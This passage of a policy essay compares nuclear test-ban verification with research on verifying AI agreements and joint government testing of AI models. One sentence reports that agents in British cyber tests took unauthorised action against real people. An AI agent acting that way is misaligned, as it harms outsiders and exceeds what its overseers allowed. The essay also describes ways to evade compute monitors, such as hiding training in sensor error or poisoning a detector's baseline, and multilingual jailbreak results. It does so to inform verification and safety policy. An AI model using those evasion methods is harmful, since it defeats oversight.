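The missing ratifications mattered in February 2026, when the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. An American official put the magnitude at 2.75, Arms Control Today reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied the accusation. The network recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, but the CTBTO (2026) said it could not determine their cause. The network can reliably identify nuclear explosions only above about 500 tonnes. By the formula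 above, magnitude 2.75 would mean about 5 tonnes in solid rock or nearly 400 tonnes in a good cavity, although the formula is unreliable for events this small. The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event, but only once the treaty is in force.

### Did the early work make the treaty possible?

The timing supports the view that politics decided the matter. The GSE had described the main features of the network by 1978, but serious negotiations on a worldwide ban did not begin until 1994. Talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed in the late 1970s, and the Reagan administration did not want a complete ban. Then the Cold War ended, the Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and the United States stopped testing in September 1992. Ringdal and his co-authors write that the negotiators were "exploiting a window of political opportunity",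 even though Ringdal was the GSE's scientific secretary for all twenty years and might be expected to give it much of the credit.

A comparison with 1963 suggests that the early work on monitoring helped. The Cuban Missile Crisis had also made a test ban politically possible, and negotiators in Moscow finished the partial ban in less than two weeks. But they had no accepted way to verify a ban on underground tests, so those tests continued for another three decades. American and Soviet weapons designers also wanted to keep testing somewhere, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, negotiators in the 1990s could no longer say that verification was impossible, and from January 1995 they had a working prototype to examine.

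In early 1996, Ringdal (1996) called seismic monitoring the best developed of the four technologies, largely because of the GSE. The treaty includes the other three, which detect sound and radioactivity, even though none had an expert group with twenty years of work behind it. Their designers copied much of the seismic network's organisation, which suggests that preparing one method can save time on others.

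The political opportunity for a treaty also passed fairly soon. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and the United States Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. The GSE took eight years from its creation to its first worldwide test. At that pace, a group that started in 1994 would have reached the same stage in 2002, although faster computers would have helped it.

It seems most likely that the end of the Cold War made governments willing to negotiate, and that the earlier research let them agree on a complete ban while they were still willing. This supports the premise that some mechanisms take years to build, and does so much better than the Moscow hotline does. It gives less support to the premise that they are cheap. Seismology also had an advantage that research on verifying AI agreements lacks, because earthquakes gave station operators daily practice and governments another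 reason to pay for the stations.

Brazil and Norway drew on this history when they proposed a similar expert group on nuclear disarmament. According to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, they see such work as neither a substitute for disarmament nor a condition of it.

### Did technical work build trust that lasted?

The GSE kept working through some of the worst years of the Cold War. It met in February 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and again in February 1984, three months after Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe. Later in 1984, the Soviet Union ran one of the three data centres in the first worldwide test. Ringdal and colleagues also say that trust among the experts made decisions about the third test easy. By then, though, relations between their governments were also good.

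Despite regular contact, the Soviet experts were not free to cooperate as they liked, and for many years they attended no technical workshops outside Geneva. They began to travel after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and in May 1987 a Soviet delegation visited NORSAR. The change of leadership gave them this freedom, and a decade of meetings had prepared them to use it.

The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s are a harder test because they involved the people who designed the weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* traces them to the Joint Verification Experiment, where American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked side by side. In 1992 the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites. Their staff later installed fences, sensors and better accounting systems at Russian sites that stored plutonium and enriched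 uranium, when Russia could hardly afford to guard them.

These friendships lasted for decades, but the conflict over Ukraine ended the cooperation. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the American energy department suspended many visits and meetings. Russia ended most of the joint security work at the end of that year, and in October 2016 it suspended an agreement on nuclear research. A parallel American programme with Chinese laboratories had begun in 1994 and collapsed within five years, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The fear that the exchanges were leaking capabilities was enough to end them, whether or not they had leaked anything.

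Seismic data could become politically sensitive again. In 1992 NORSAR and a Russian institute built a small array at Apatity, in the Russian Arctic, and sent its recordings to Norway by satellite. New Russian rules stopped the transmissions in September 2020, though the two institutes continued to compare their earthquake bulletins.

Trust between specialists evidently sped up joint work and settled some technical disputes, but it did not stop governments from ending the work when relations broke down. The treaty network has proved more durable. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep its monitoring stations running despite withdrawing its ratification, and the network depends less on any one relationship because many countries operate stations and receive the data. It still depends on those countries for money, and in August 2026 The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications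 as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring.

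## Research on verifying AI agreements before any exist

No treaty limits the training or use of powerful AI models, but researchers have worked since about 2020 on how states could check compliance with one, much as seismologists prepared for the nuclear test ban. By late 2026 they had produced detailed designs and run a few small trials, but no state could yet rely on the technical parts of those designs.

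### What inspectors would have to check

Most verification designs focus on computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find a copied file. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) imagine states declaring their large computing clusters and what each one is doing. Inspectors would then have to confirm that each cluster is being used as declared and within the rules, and that nobody is secretly using large amounts of computing power.

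This leaves four ways to cheat. A company could lie about what a cluster did, describe a forbidden job honestly and hope nobody notices, run an undeclared job on a declared cluster, or build a cluster in secret. A cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so excellent checks at known data centres achieve little if a government can hide another one.

Inspectors would also have to do this without learning much else. A full declaration includes model weights and training code, which a rival would want. Baker and colleagues therefore want the checks to run on secure computers that release little more than a pass or a fail.

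### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues draw on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of verification, of which three are technical and three rely on people.

Security features in AI chips would give inspectors the clearest view of how the chips are used. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of each job's code, data and resulting model. The records would expose false declarations and undeclared jobs, and a chip that blocked forbidden work would be useless in a secret cluster. Some of these features are already on sale, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot of confidential model tests. But inspectors would have to trust hardware that the other side owns and may have made. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a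 highly certified Intel security module. Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. Owners can rarely repair hardware flaws, and replacing four million chips at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars.

Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Analysts compare the sample with the declared job. They can also re-run a random piece of the job on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. This would catch a false declaration or an extra job on a known cluster, but not a secret cluster. Taps fail if the owner encrypts the traffic and keeps the key, or if the chips communicate over links that the taps cannot reach. Engineers could add simple taps to existing clusters, but complete coverage would require redesigning some of the hardware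 around the chips.

Analogue sensors measure properties such as power draw and temperature. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips did, then check whether the declared jobs account for it. If a job runs unusually slowly, or the chips draw more power than it needs, the chips may also be doing undeclared work. The sensors are simple and work with existing chips, though precise monitoring might take one sensor per chip, or millions in total. An owner could still hide work within the margin of error or invent a job to explain the readings. The methods for analysing the readings were unfinished in 2025.

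Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start soon. Inspectors would regularly meet employees in person, let them see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, and perhaps pay those who report a violation. Secrets are hard to keep in large teams, such as the 287 contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4 or the 1,254 Google listed for its Gemini models. A government could try to prevent leaks by using a small, closely watched group, which will get easier as AI does more of the research.

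Interviews could also start soon. Inspectors would question employees on a narrow list of subjects and look for inconsistencies, which can expose people who never meant to reveal anything. Well-rehearsed liars would go undetected. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies already operate and don't need permission from the state they are watching. They can look for all four kinds of cheating by recruiting informants, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. But good counterintelligence can defeat these methods, and other countries may have no way to check what an agency says it found.

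Secret clusters particularly weaken the technical layers of verification, because inspectors cannot install sensors in buildings they don't know about. Satellites can miss underground or underwater data centres, and a government could spread a training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer to track the chips, which come from a few suppliers. Chips that left the factory before tracking began are harder to find.

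### What a 5 percent error could hide

A declared cluster of 10,000 chips running for 90 days provides 900,000 chip-days. If inspectors know its total use only to within 5 percent, the owner could hide 45,000 chip-days, equal to 500 chips running for the whole period.

What this could train depends on the chip. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the hidden work comes to

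45,000 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (model weight) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with *N* parameters takes 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², operations. By this formula, the hidden allowance would be enough to train a model of about 115 billion parameters. That training would use about five times the computing that went into GPT-3 in 2020, and less than a tenth of outside estimates for GPT-4 in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 116,000 chip-days for its V3 model of December 2024, and the hidden allowance would have covered about two-fifths of that.

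Whether such a run would matter depends on the rule. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, collected the thresholds that laws and treaty proposals use:

| Threshold in operations | Where it appears | Size of the hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Strictest treaty proposal | 1,600 times the threshold |
| 10²³ | Another treaty proposal | 16 times |
| 10²⁴ | Another treaty proposal | 1.6 times |
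| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 16 percent of the threshold |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 1.6 percent |

A 5 percent error is tolerable for a rule set at the European threshold but too large for most of the treaty proposals. The same percentage also hides more operations as clusters grow. At 100,000 chips, it would hide 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and inspectors would need to know the total to within about 3 percent to rule out a run above the European threshold.

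These figures are for training a model from scratch. A state that already had a powerful model could do more damage with 45,000 chip-days by removing the model's safeguards or specialising it in cyberattacks. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit a period when a small hidden share of computing is not dangerous, and that this period may not last.

### Timelines and money

Scher and Thiergart surveyed possible mechanisms in November 2024 and judged that the vast majority needed years of research. Their estimates vary widely:

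| Mechanism | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible at once, given access |
| Slow data links between small groups of chips, so that the groups can answer users but not train together efficiently | Minor changes to existing technology |
| A tamper-proof processor attached to each chip to check its work | Less than two years to design and test one version, which owners could then add to existing chips |
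| AI systems that refuse to help break agreements | A few years for the systems of 2024, perhaps extremely difficult for later ones |

They also thought that states with the political will could probably verify many agreements very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who can visit a data centre have less need for chips that report their own location.

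Little money has gone into the technical work. Baker and colleagues found 4.1 million dollars in grants for attached processors in 2024, and an expected 2 to 10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms, some of which have purposes other than verification. The American seismic programme Vela Uniform had spent dozens of times as much by 1970, though that included monitoring stations. There seems to be no public total for 2026. The British research agency ARIA is spending nearly 50 million pounds on secure coordination between AI agents, according to its *Funded projects*. Some of the programme's cryptography may help inspectors, but its purpose is not to verify treaties.

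The research fits the premise that early preparation costs little, but putting its results into practice might be expensive, as the $120 billion for replacement chips suggests.

### Trials in 2026

The most detailed trial so far, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), tested an analogue sensor. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector learned to recognize the permitted work (answering prompts and sitting idle) and flagged anything else. Kimpson then tried to hide training in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work or disturbing its rhythm. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training. Running continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of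 permitted work.

These results are better than Scher and Thiergart had expected of power measurements, but they come from one chip rather than a data centre. If every chip in a cluster of 10,000 produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. The model in the trial was tiny by current standards. The permitted work included no training, so the method is untested against an owner who declares one training run and hides another.

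A dishonest owner could also corrupt the recordings the detector learns from. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the detector then missed one type of hidden training completely. It still caught undisguised training, so a routine test would not have revealed the fault. Inspectors would need another way to know what a chip was doing while they made their recordings.

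Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two larger pilots that are under way. Amodo, an engineering firm, is combining network taps with re-running jobs on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has equipped racks of older chips on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make its results more convincing than tests run by the tools' builders.

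Other researchers are trying to remove the need for hardware that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a cluster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies catastrophic risks from AI, describes another system in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. In that system, the only parts both sides must trust are simple analogue ones that both can inspect.

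All this work concerns declared clusters. The fingerprinting paper does not cover secret ones, and research on finding them is still mostly theoretical. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to track chips and enforce limits, but assesses only their technical feasibility, not legal obstacles or objections based on sovereignty. Since anyone cheating will look for the weakest point, better sensors may add little until chip tracking improves.

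Research on verification is growing. In May, over 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems (FAR.AI, *AViD Workshop 2026*). On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so (Fortune, 2026). In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study published in November, Chinese and Western researchers judge that the mechanisms for verification between their countries "vary in maturity" and call for more research, testing and contact with governments and industry (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

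### The lead-time argument

The case for doing this work now is that governments may suddenly want an agreement. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated quickly. An AI disaster or near miss might have the same effect, and negotiators would then ask what they could verify. Engineers would have to build pilots and let skilled attackers try to break them before manufacturing devices in large numbers. If they started only after the crisis, governments might lose interest before they finished.

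An agreement would still be possible without verification tools, but it would be cruder. The blogger David (in Somerville), who does not claim to be an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, so governments would give up much less by signing.

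#### Is politics the real obstacle?

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments with enough political will could verify many agreements almost immediately. This supports the view that governments lack political will, which better sensors would not give them. Washington and Beijing have not yet publicly defined an AI incident, a far easier task than opening their data centres.

The usual reply is that research can lower the amount of political will an agreement needs. Oxford Martin AIGI's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that early research can improve the prospects for agreements by reducing their costs and the security worries they cause. A leader needs far more support at home to let foreign inspectors into a secret laboratory than to accept a sealed meter on a power cable. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda also advises technical preparation even when a political opportunity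 seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts (Panda 2026, in *Trust, but P(verify)*).

This reply seems right, and it justifies a modest research budget, though the money would be wasted if no opportunity came. It does not show that working tools would lead governments to negotiate.

#### Will the tools be out of date?

Chips and training methods change every year. A verification device designed for today's chips may not work with the next generation, and better algorithms let a violator do more with the same amount of hidden computing. If companies learn to train well across many small sites, inspectors will have to monitor much smaller data centres. Seismologists detecting nuclear tests didn't have this problem, because the physics of an explosion stayed the same while they improved their instruments.

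Baker and colleagues concede much of this. They doubt that any fixed limit on computing could hold indefinitely, and see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while societies prepare defences against what those models can do. Some of the work, such as interview procedures and secure shared data centres, stays useful for longer because it doesn't depend on one generation of chips. Kimpson's detector may also last longer. It needs no examples of forbidden training, so a new training method would not automatically defeat it, although inspectors would need fresh recordings for each new kind of permitted work.

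Rapid change is also a reason to begin tracking chips early, because inspectors may later have to find any untracked chip sold this year. More money can perhaps make up for a delay in sensor research, but it will not restore missing records of where chips went after they left the factory.

#### Who else could use them?

The most serious objection is that verification tools could enable surveillance or concentrate power. A network tap could contain hidden spying equipment. If chips need regular permission to keep working, whoever grants it can shut down a rival's industry. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification mechanisms could be misused, and that research on them could show cheaters how to evade them.

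China has already shown this fear. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia and asked whether the company's H20 chips contained a "backdoor" through which someone could track them or switch them off. Nvidia denied it. American politicians had been calling for location checks on exported chips, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses these checks as a way to enforce export controls against smuggling. If the United States first uses location checks to deny chips to China, it will be hard to present them later as neutral equipment for a treaty.

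As safeguards, Baker and colleagues suggest that states monitor only very large clusters, that both sides examine the designs of the devices and take random samples apart, and that several parties approve any order to disable chips. Cryptography may also help. Lawfare explains that it can let one state prove that it ran an agreed test on its own data without revealing the data. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that recent analyses consider the leading technique, zero-knowledge proofs, promising but still too demanding for the largest training runs.

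These safeguards are more convincing for tools that only report than for tools that can also stop a chip. A corrupted sensor might leak secrets or miss a violation, but a corrupted off switch could disable hospitals and banks that depend on the chips. Research on sensors, taps and interviews can go ahead before anyone decides who should control an off switch, and a first agreement could leave the switch out.

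## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes and what it can leak

Verification can show that a company trained the model it declared, but governments have to test the model to learn what it can do. Since November 2024, institutes from nine countries and the European Union have been working on common test methods, and they have published three joint exercises, none of which included China. Testing with a rival is harder to arrange because the rival can also learn how to obtain a model's dangerous abilities from the work that reveals them.

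### The network and its members

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the launch, they announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute.

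The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the network's members did the same, renaming the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind testing. Britain coordinates the network, and DSIT, its technology ministry, wants to help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego that December, and NIST (2026) wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

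The members met again in Seoul in July 2026. By then, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they had completed their first guidance document, 20 months after the launch. The document advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), recording their settings and drawing out a model's full abilities. There seems to have been no fourth joint exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), published in November, found none after July 2025. Smaller groups have continued testing. Singapore and South Korea tested whether AI agents leak data during routine work, and people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to extract data from AI apps in a contest (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*,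 2026).

China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared publicly around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of universities, laboratories and state think tanks, not a government agency with its own testing staff. Its founders meant it to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, but it is not a member of the network. It is unclear whether the association could get a Chinese company to hand over an unreleased model, as the British and American institutes have done with American companies.

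### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Open and closed models, names withheld |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general questions | Harmful requests, hacking | Agent tasks involving fraud and data leaks, hacking |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
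| Members that ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK, Australia, Japan | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

The most useful result of the first exercise, a pilot, was a disagreement between the institutes' scores. Three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, each with eight worked examples. Singapore measured 89.9 percent correct, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had allowed answers of different lengths and that their software extracted the final answer differently. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

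A reading test produced a larger gap, this time because each team wrote its own instructions. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. None of the three made a mistake, but if an agreement had banned models that score above 80 on such a test, this model would have been banned based on the American score but not the other two.

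The February 2025 exercise tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore put 699 prompts to two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Members translated them into nine other languages, a third AI model graded the answers, and native speakers checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were generally slightly weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent. Some answers in Kiswahili, Malay and Mandarin opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

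Britain led a second strand, on hacking, with 40 public tasks in English and Korean and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, each run ten times. The members had agreed on prompts and software beforehand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time that had gone into reconciling results in the pilot.

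The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which plan and use tools to carry out a task. The United States did not take part. Singapore's strand used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools, some of them written by France and Kenya. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the judges, again AI models, received a record of everything the agent did, including its reasoning. An agent that plans something harmful and then fails would look safe to a judge that saw only the outcome.

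The agents passed only about 40 percent of the tasks in English, and even the best combinations of model and risk reached only 60 to 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent in the February exercise. The comparison is rough because the models and topics were different. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases and were too lenient in most languages, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

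The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking strand. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, barely increased the number of successes. More randomness in the output made one model worse and hardly affected the other. Bugs in the test environment appeared in 13 to 40 percent of the failed tasks, so the scores may be too low.

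### What the exercises achieved

The members now know which settings to fix in advance, and they share two software tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. They have also practised tracing a disagreement to its cause. A government needs all of this to interpret a foreign test result.

Institutes do not benefit equally from joint testing. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing them. No report shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but the exercise used Singapore's instruments to score them, and the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A member in Kenya's position may be unable to repeat a result it contributed to.

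The exercises' published results do not cover the tests that would matter most in an emergency: those of unreleased frontier models, knowledge of biological weapons, and attempts by a model to escape human control. The February 2025 report cautions against treating its results as evidence that a model is safe or fit for release. There seems to be no public case of a government restricting a model because another member's test found a danger. After two years, the network's results are still not a basis for such decisions, which supports the premise that shared testing takes years to become dependable.

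### Unreleased models and the quarrel with Britain

Britain and the United States went further on their own in late 2024, when their institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. According to NIST, they ran "separate but complementary tests" of each model during a limited period of access and gave OpenAI the o1 findings before it released the model. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that even these two allies treated their biological results for Claude differently.

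In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to an American official, the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. This makes sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since the first government to test it can repair its own systems before anyone else knows where the flaws are.

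The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British access survived, but it evidently depends on the goodwill of both the White House and the companies. Britain is one of the United States' closest allies, so American officials would presumably be far more cautious with China.

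### The plan to exchange methods with China

Bessent nonetheless expects the new dialogue with Beijing to include an exchange of testing methods. The Straits Times reported that he spoke only of "best practices" in his November speech and did not promise that either country would test the other's models or see its test results. Neither government has said which institutes would take part or when they would begin.

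The United States would first have to decide which testing practices it is willing to share. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but chose not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The administration is unlikely to share with Beijing a framework it has withheld from the American public. CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmarks would be an easy place to start because Chinese testers can already download it. Discussing it would still show each side how the other interprets benchmark scores.

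### How joint testing can leak

The test questions can leak knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, specialists must write questions about the steps that usually defeat amateurs, along with the correct answers. The finished test is a guide to what a weapon-maker needs to learn. A government that wants a dangerous model could also use it to measure progress. In a piece connected with the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute, a member of the network, argued for openness about methods but "selective disclosure" of biological, chemical and cyber test data. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data, where they would spoil the test.

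Testers also develop elicitation techniques, which draw out abilities that a model does not show at first. In a harmless example from the pilot's reading test, better instructions raised the score of an unchanged model by more than nine points. The same skill applied to a hacking test would give whoever had it a better hacking tool. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as an elicitation technique, and developers later built it into their products.

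Access to the model is a third risk. The pilot and the February exercise avoided it by using models whose weights were already public. A foreign tester could send prompts to a secret model and receive its answers without holding the weights. But someone who collects enough answers can use them for distillation, as American agencies accused Chinese companies of doing in September. Testers who want to examine a model's internal workings need much closer access, which makes theft easier.

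Successful tests produce new secrets. A team that discovers how to jailbreak a rival's model can use the method against every customer of that model until the developer fixes it. A team that tests a model's hacking ability on real software may end up with a list of unrepaired flaws. Agents can also cause harm outside the test. In August 2026, Xinhua reported that agents in British cyber tests with open internet access had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

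Finally, a participant may come to spy. In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, defended dialogue with China partly by saying that without it Americans could not understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was talking about dialogue in general, but her remark gives Chinese officials good reason to be wary of letting American testers near a model. Jointly built software carries a related danger, because one side could hide a backdoor in it.

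### Which cooperation is least risky

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rated four areas of work against four risks. The areas are shared protocols (written standards and good practice), research on verification, evaluations, and infrastructure such as testing software or a shared computing centre. The table lists them from lowest to highest risk:

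| Area | Advances AI abilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
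| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are suitable for cooperation because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Both countries have existing material to build on. Several Western companies have published safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies have signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Verification research is also suitable because the parties can limit it to claims they have already made to each other.

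Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out joint evaluations between rivals, because the risk depends on the subject. Testing whether a model produces false or biased statements requires no weapons knowledge, and neither does basic research on why test scores are unreliable. High-level testing software such as Inspect and Moonshot probably reveals little about anyone's secret systems. As a precedent, they cite the United States sharing basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

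The ratings are researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they leave out the benefits of each kind of work. They date from April 2025, a year before Mythos showed how good a model could be at finding software flaws. A rating of "moderate" now looks too low for joint tests of hacking ability, and perhaps for biological tests. The order of the areas has probably not changed.

### Precautions and what they cost

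Two governments could share their testing methods but not their results. This would be worthwhile because each would test its own models better, but neither would learn whether the other had built something dangerous. The pilot also suggests that sharing written methods is not enough. Its three teams had documented their choices, but their mathematics scores still differed by more than five points, and they found the reason only by sharing their code and logs. The governments would also have to withhold their elicitation methods, although a test without them may miss the abilities that governments most need to know about.

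Testing older or openly available models avoids exposing the newest ones, and all participants can run the same file on their own machines. However, the findings may not apply to newer models. The agents in the third exercise gained almost nothing from a larger token budget, but the exercise's report warns that more capable models might. A budget chosen for an older model could therefore be too small to show what a newer one can do.

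If each side tests only its own models and reports the scores, neither has to give the other access to its weights, but each has to trust the other's testing. Honest teams got scores of 73 and 83 from the same model in the reading test, so a dishonest team could choose weak instructions, report the lower score, and defend every step as normal practice. The institutes could first test the same open model together and compare logs, which would show that both know how to run the test, but not that either will run it honestly at home. Sealed computing environments could help because they can keep test data private from the model's owner, but Bucknall and colleagues describe only early demonstrations.

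The safest joint test for the United States and China would be close to the 2024 pilot, with an open model, harmless tasks and full exchange of logs. It would leak very little, but neither government would learn from it whether the other's latest model was dangerous. It could still be worth doing, because an official who receives a foreign test result in an emergency will have little time to learn how the people behind it work.

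### Can testing lend false approval?

Critics worry that a government test makes a model look safer than anyone knows it to be. A company can announce that a national institute examined its model, and customers may assume the model passed. This concern has grown as models have become more capable. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading companies have promised to give evaluators access.

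The network's own findings support the critics. Judge models disagreed with people in about a quarter of cases, and test environments broke. A few weeks of access before a launch also leave little time to find a rare failure or learn how to draw out a hidden ability. A low score may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers failed to draw out a harmful ability.

The joint exercises never certified anything, and their reports state their limits clearly. Incomplete tests can still be useful, because finding a dangerous ability is strong evidence that a model has it, even though finding nothing is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Abolishing the institutes would be worse, because governments would then have only what companies say about their own models.

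The danger is greater when governments share results across borders. A government with its own testers can question a company's claims, but one that relies on an ally's summary may not know how long the test lasted or what it left out. France's institute recommends that testers agree at the start what decision their work will inform, and that any report make its limitations clear. A joint report should also describe the kind of access the testers had, how hard they tried to draw out dangerous abilities, and which of those abilities they did not test for. The February 2025 warning about fitness for release was only one sentence long, and a minister who reads only the headline of the next report will miss any similar warning.

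## Pandemic and reactor plans made for the wrong emergency

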